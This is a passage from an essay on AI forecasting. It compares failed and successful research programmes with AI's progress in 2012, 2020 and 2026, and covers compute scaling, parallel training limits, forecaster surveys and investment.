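| Fifth Generation | No | Only for speed | Yes, for processors | No |
| Strategic Computing | For speech and parallel computers | Only for some parts | Yes, for chips | Mostly no |
| NIH doubling | Unclear | No | Slowly | No |

Apollo succeeded without the last condition because one government paid for the whole project. Crewed Moon landings ended in 1972, after that government cut the funding.

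The table does not test the conditions, because they were chosen after the results were known and could have been made to fit all five cases. The first column was also harder to fill in at the time than it looks now. In 1983, many good computer scientists would have put "yes" for expert systems. To use the conditions fairly, a forecaster would have to judge each one only on evidence that existed on the date of the forecast.

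### AI in 2012

In 2012 AI met one condition, because researchers in fields such as image recognition compared their systems on shared tests. AlexNet showed that a large dataset and fast chips could greatly improve a neural network, but it was a single result on one task.

Graphics chips were available, but researchers did not yet know how to use many of them together. According to OpenAI's analysis, few people trained neural networks on them before 2012, and most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips because the tools for using more were uncommon. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100.

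Developers usually split training across chips by giving each one different examples and combining the results before each update to the network. Beyond a certain number of examples per update, each extra one adds little, so doubling the number of chips cuts training time by much less than half. A company with a billion dollars in 2015 could not have usefully spent most of it on one training run.

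This partly excuses the researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in May and June 2016. For several years they had seen larger runs prove of limited value, and Baidu's curves would not appear for more than a year. Moravec and a few others had bet on computation much earlier, but without that kind of evidence. In 2012, hardly anyone could have known, rather than guessed, that AI would meet the conditions.

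### AI in 2020

By 2020 AI met three of the four conditions, at least for language and images. The Baidu curves and then GPT-3 showed that neural networks improved predictably with scale. Developers could use pretraining loss and standard benchmarks to check whether a larger run had worked, though they had no measure of how far away human-level AI was. The supply of inputs could also grow. According to OpenAI, by 2017 researchers had got around the earlier limits with methods such as processing far more examples at once and training many variants of a network in parallel. The largest runs still used only a tiny share of the world's hardware.

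The Baidu paper was published in late 2017 and OpenAI's analysis in May 2018, and Cotra used the same kind of evidence in a forecast in 2020. The researchers whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2019 had access to most of this evidence, but their median date for human-level AI was no earlier than the median in 2016. The failed programmes of the 1980s only partly justify their forecasts, because those programmes failed mainly for relying on a method that did not improve with scale, and the leading systems no longer had that problem.

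The history still gave forecasters reason to doubt the fourth condition. Companies already used neural networks in their products, but nobody had shown that a much larger language model would earn enough to pay for the next one. Thinking Machines had built impressive computers but went bankrupt because too few private customers wanted them. In 2020 a forecaster could make a good argument that customers would pay for large language models, but could not yet confirm it.

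### AI in 2026

By 2026, it was clear that results were attracting money. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the prospect of more, had drawn in even larger sums of investment. Anthropic spent more than three times as much on compute in a single quarter as Strategic Computing spent in ten years, after adjusting for inflation. It is less certain that results will keep attracting money, because the largest technology companies now spend more on infrastructure than their operations bring in.

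Chips and data-centre capacity are in short supply, so extra money now buys less computation in the short run than it did in 2020. Developers can still measure progress, but they need new tests every year or two as models master the old ones.

AI for robots has not clearly met even the first condition. Data on physical movement is so scarce that it is hard to say how much robots would improve with a hundred times as much.
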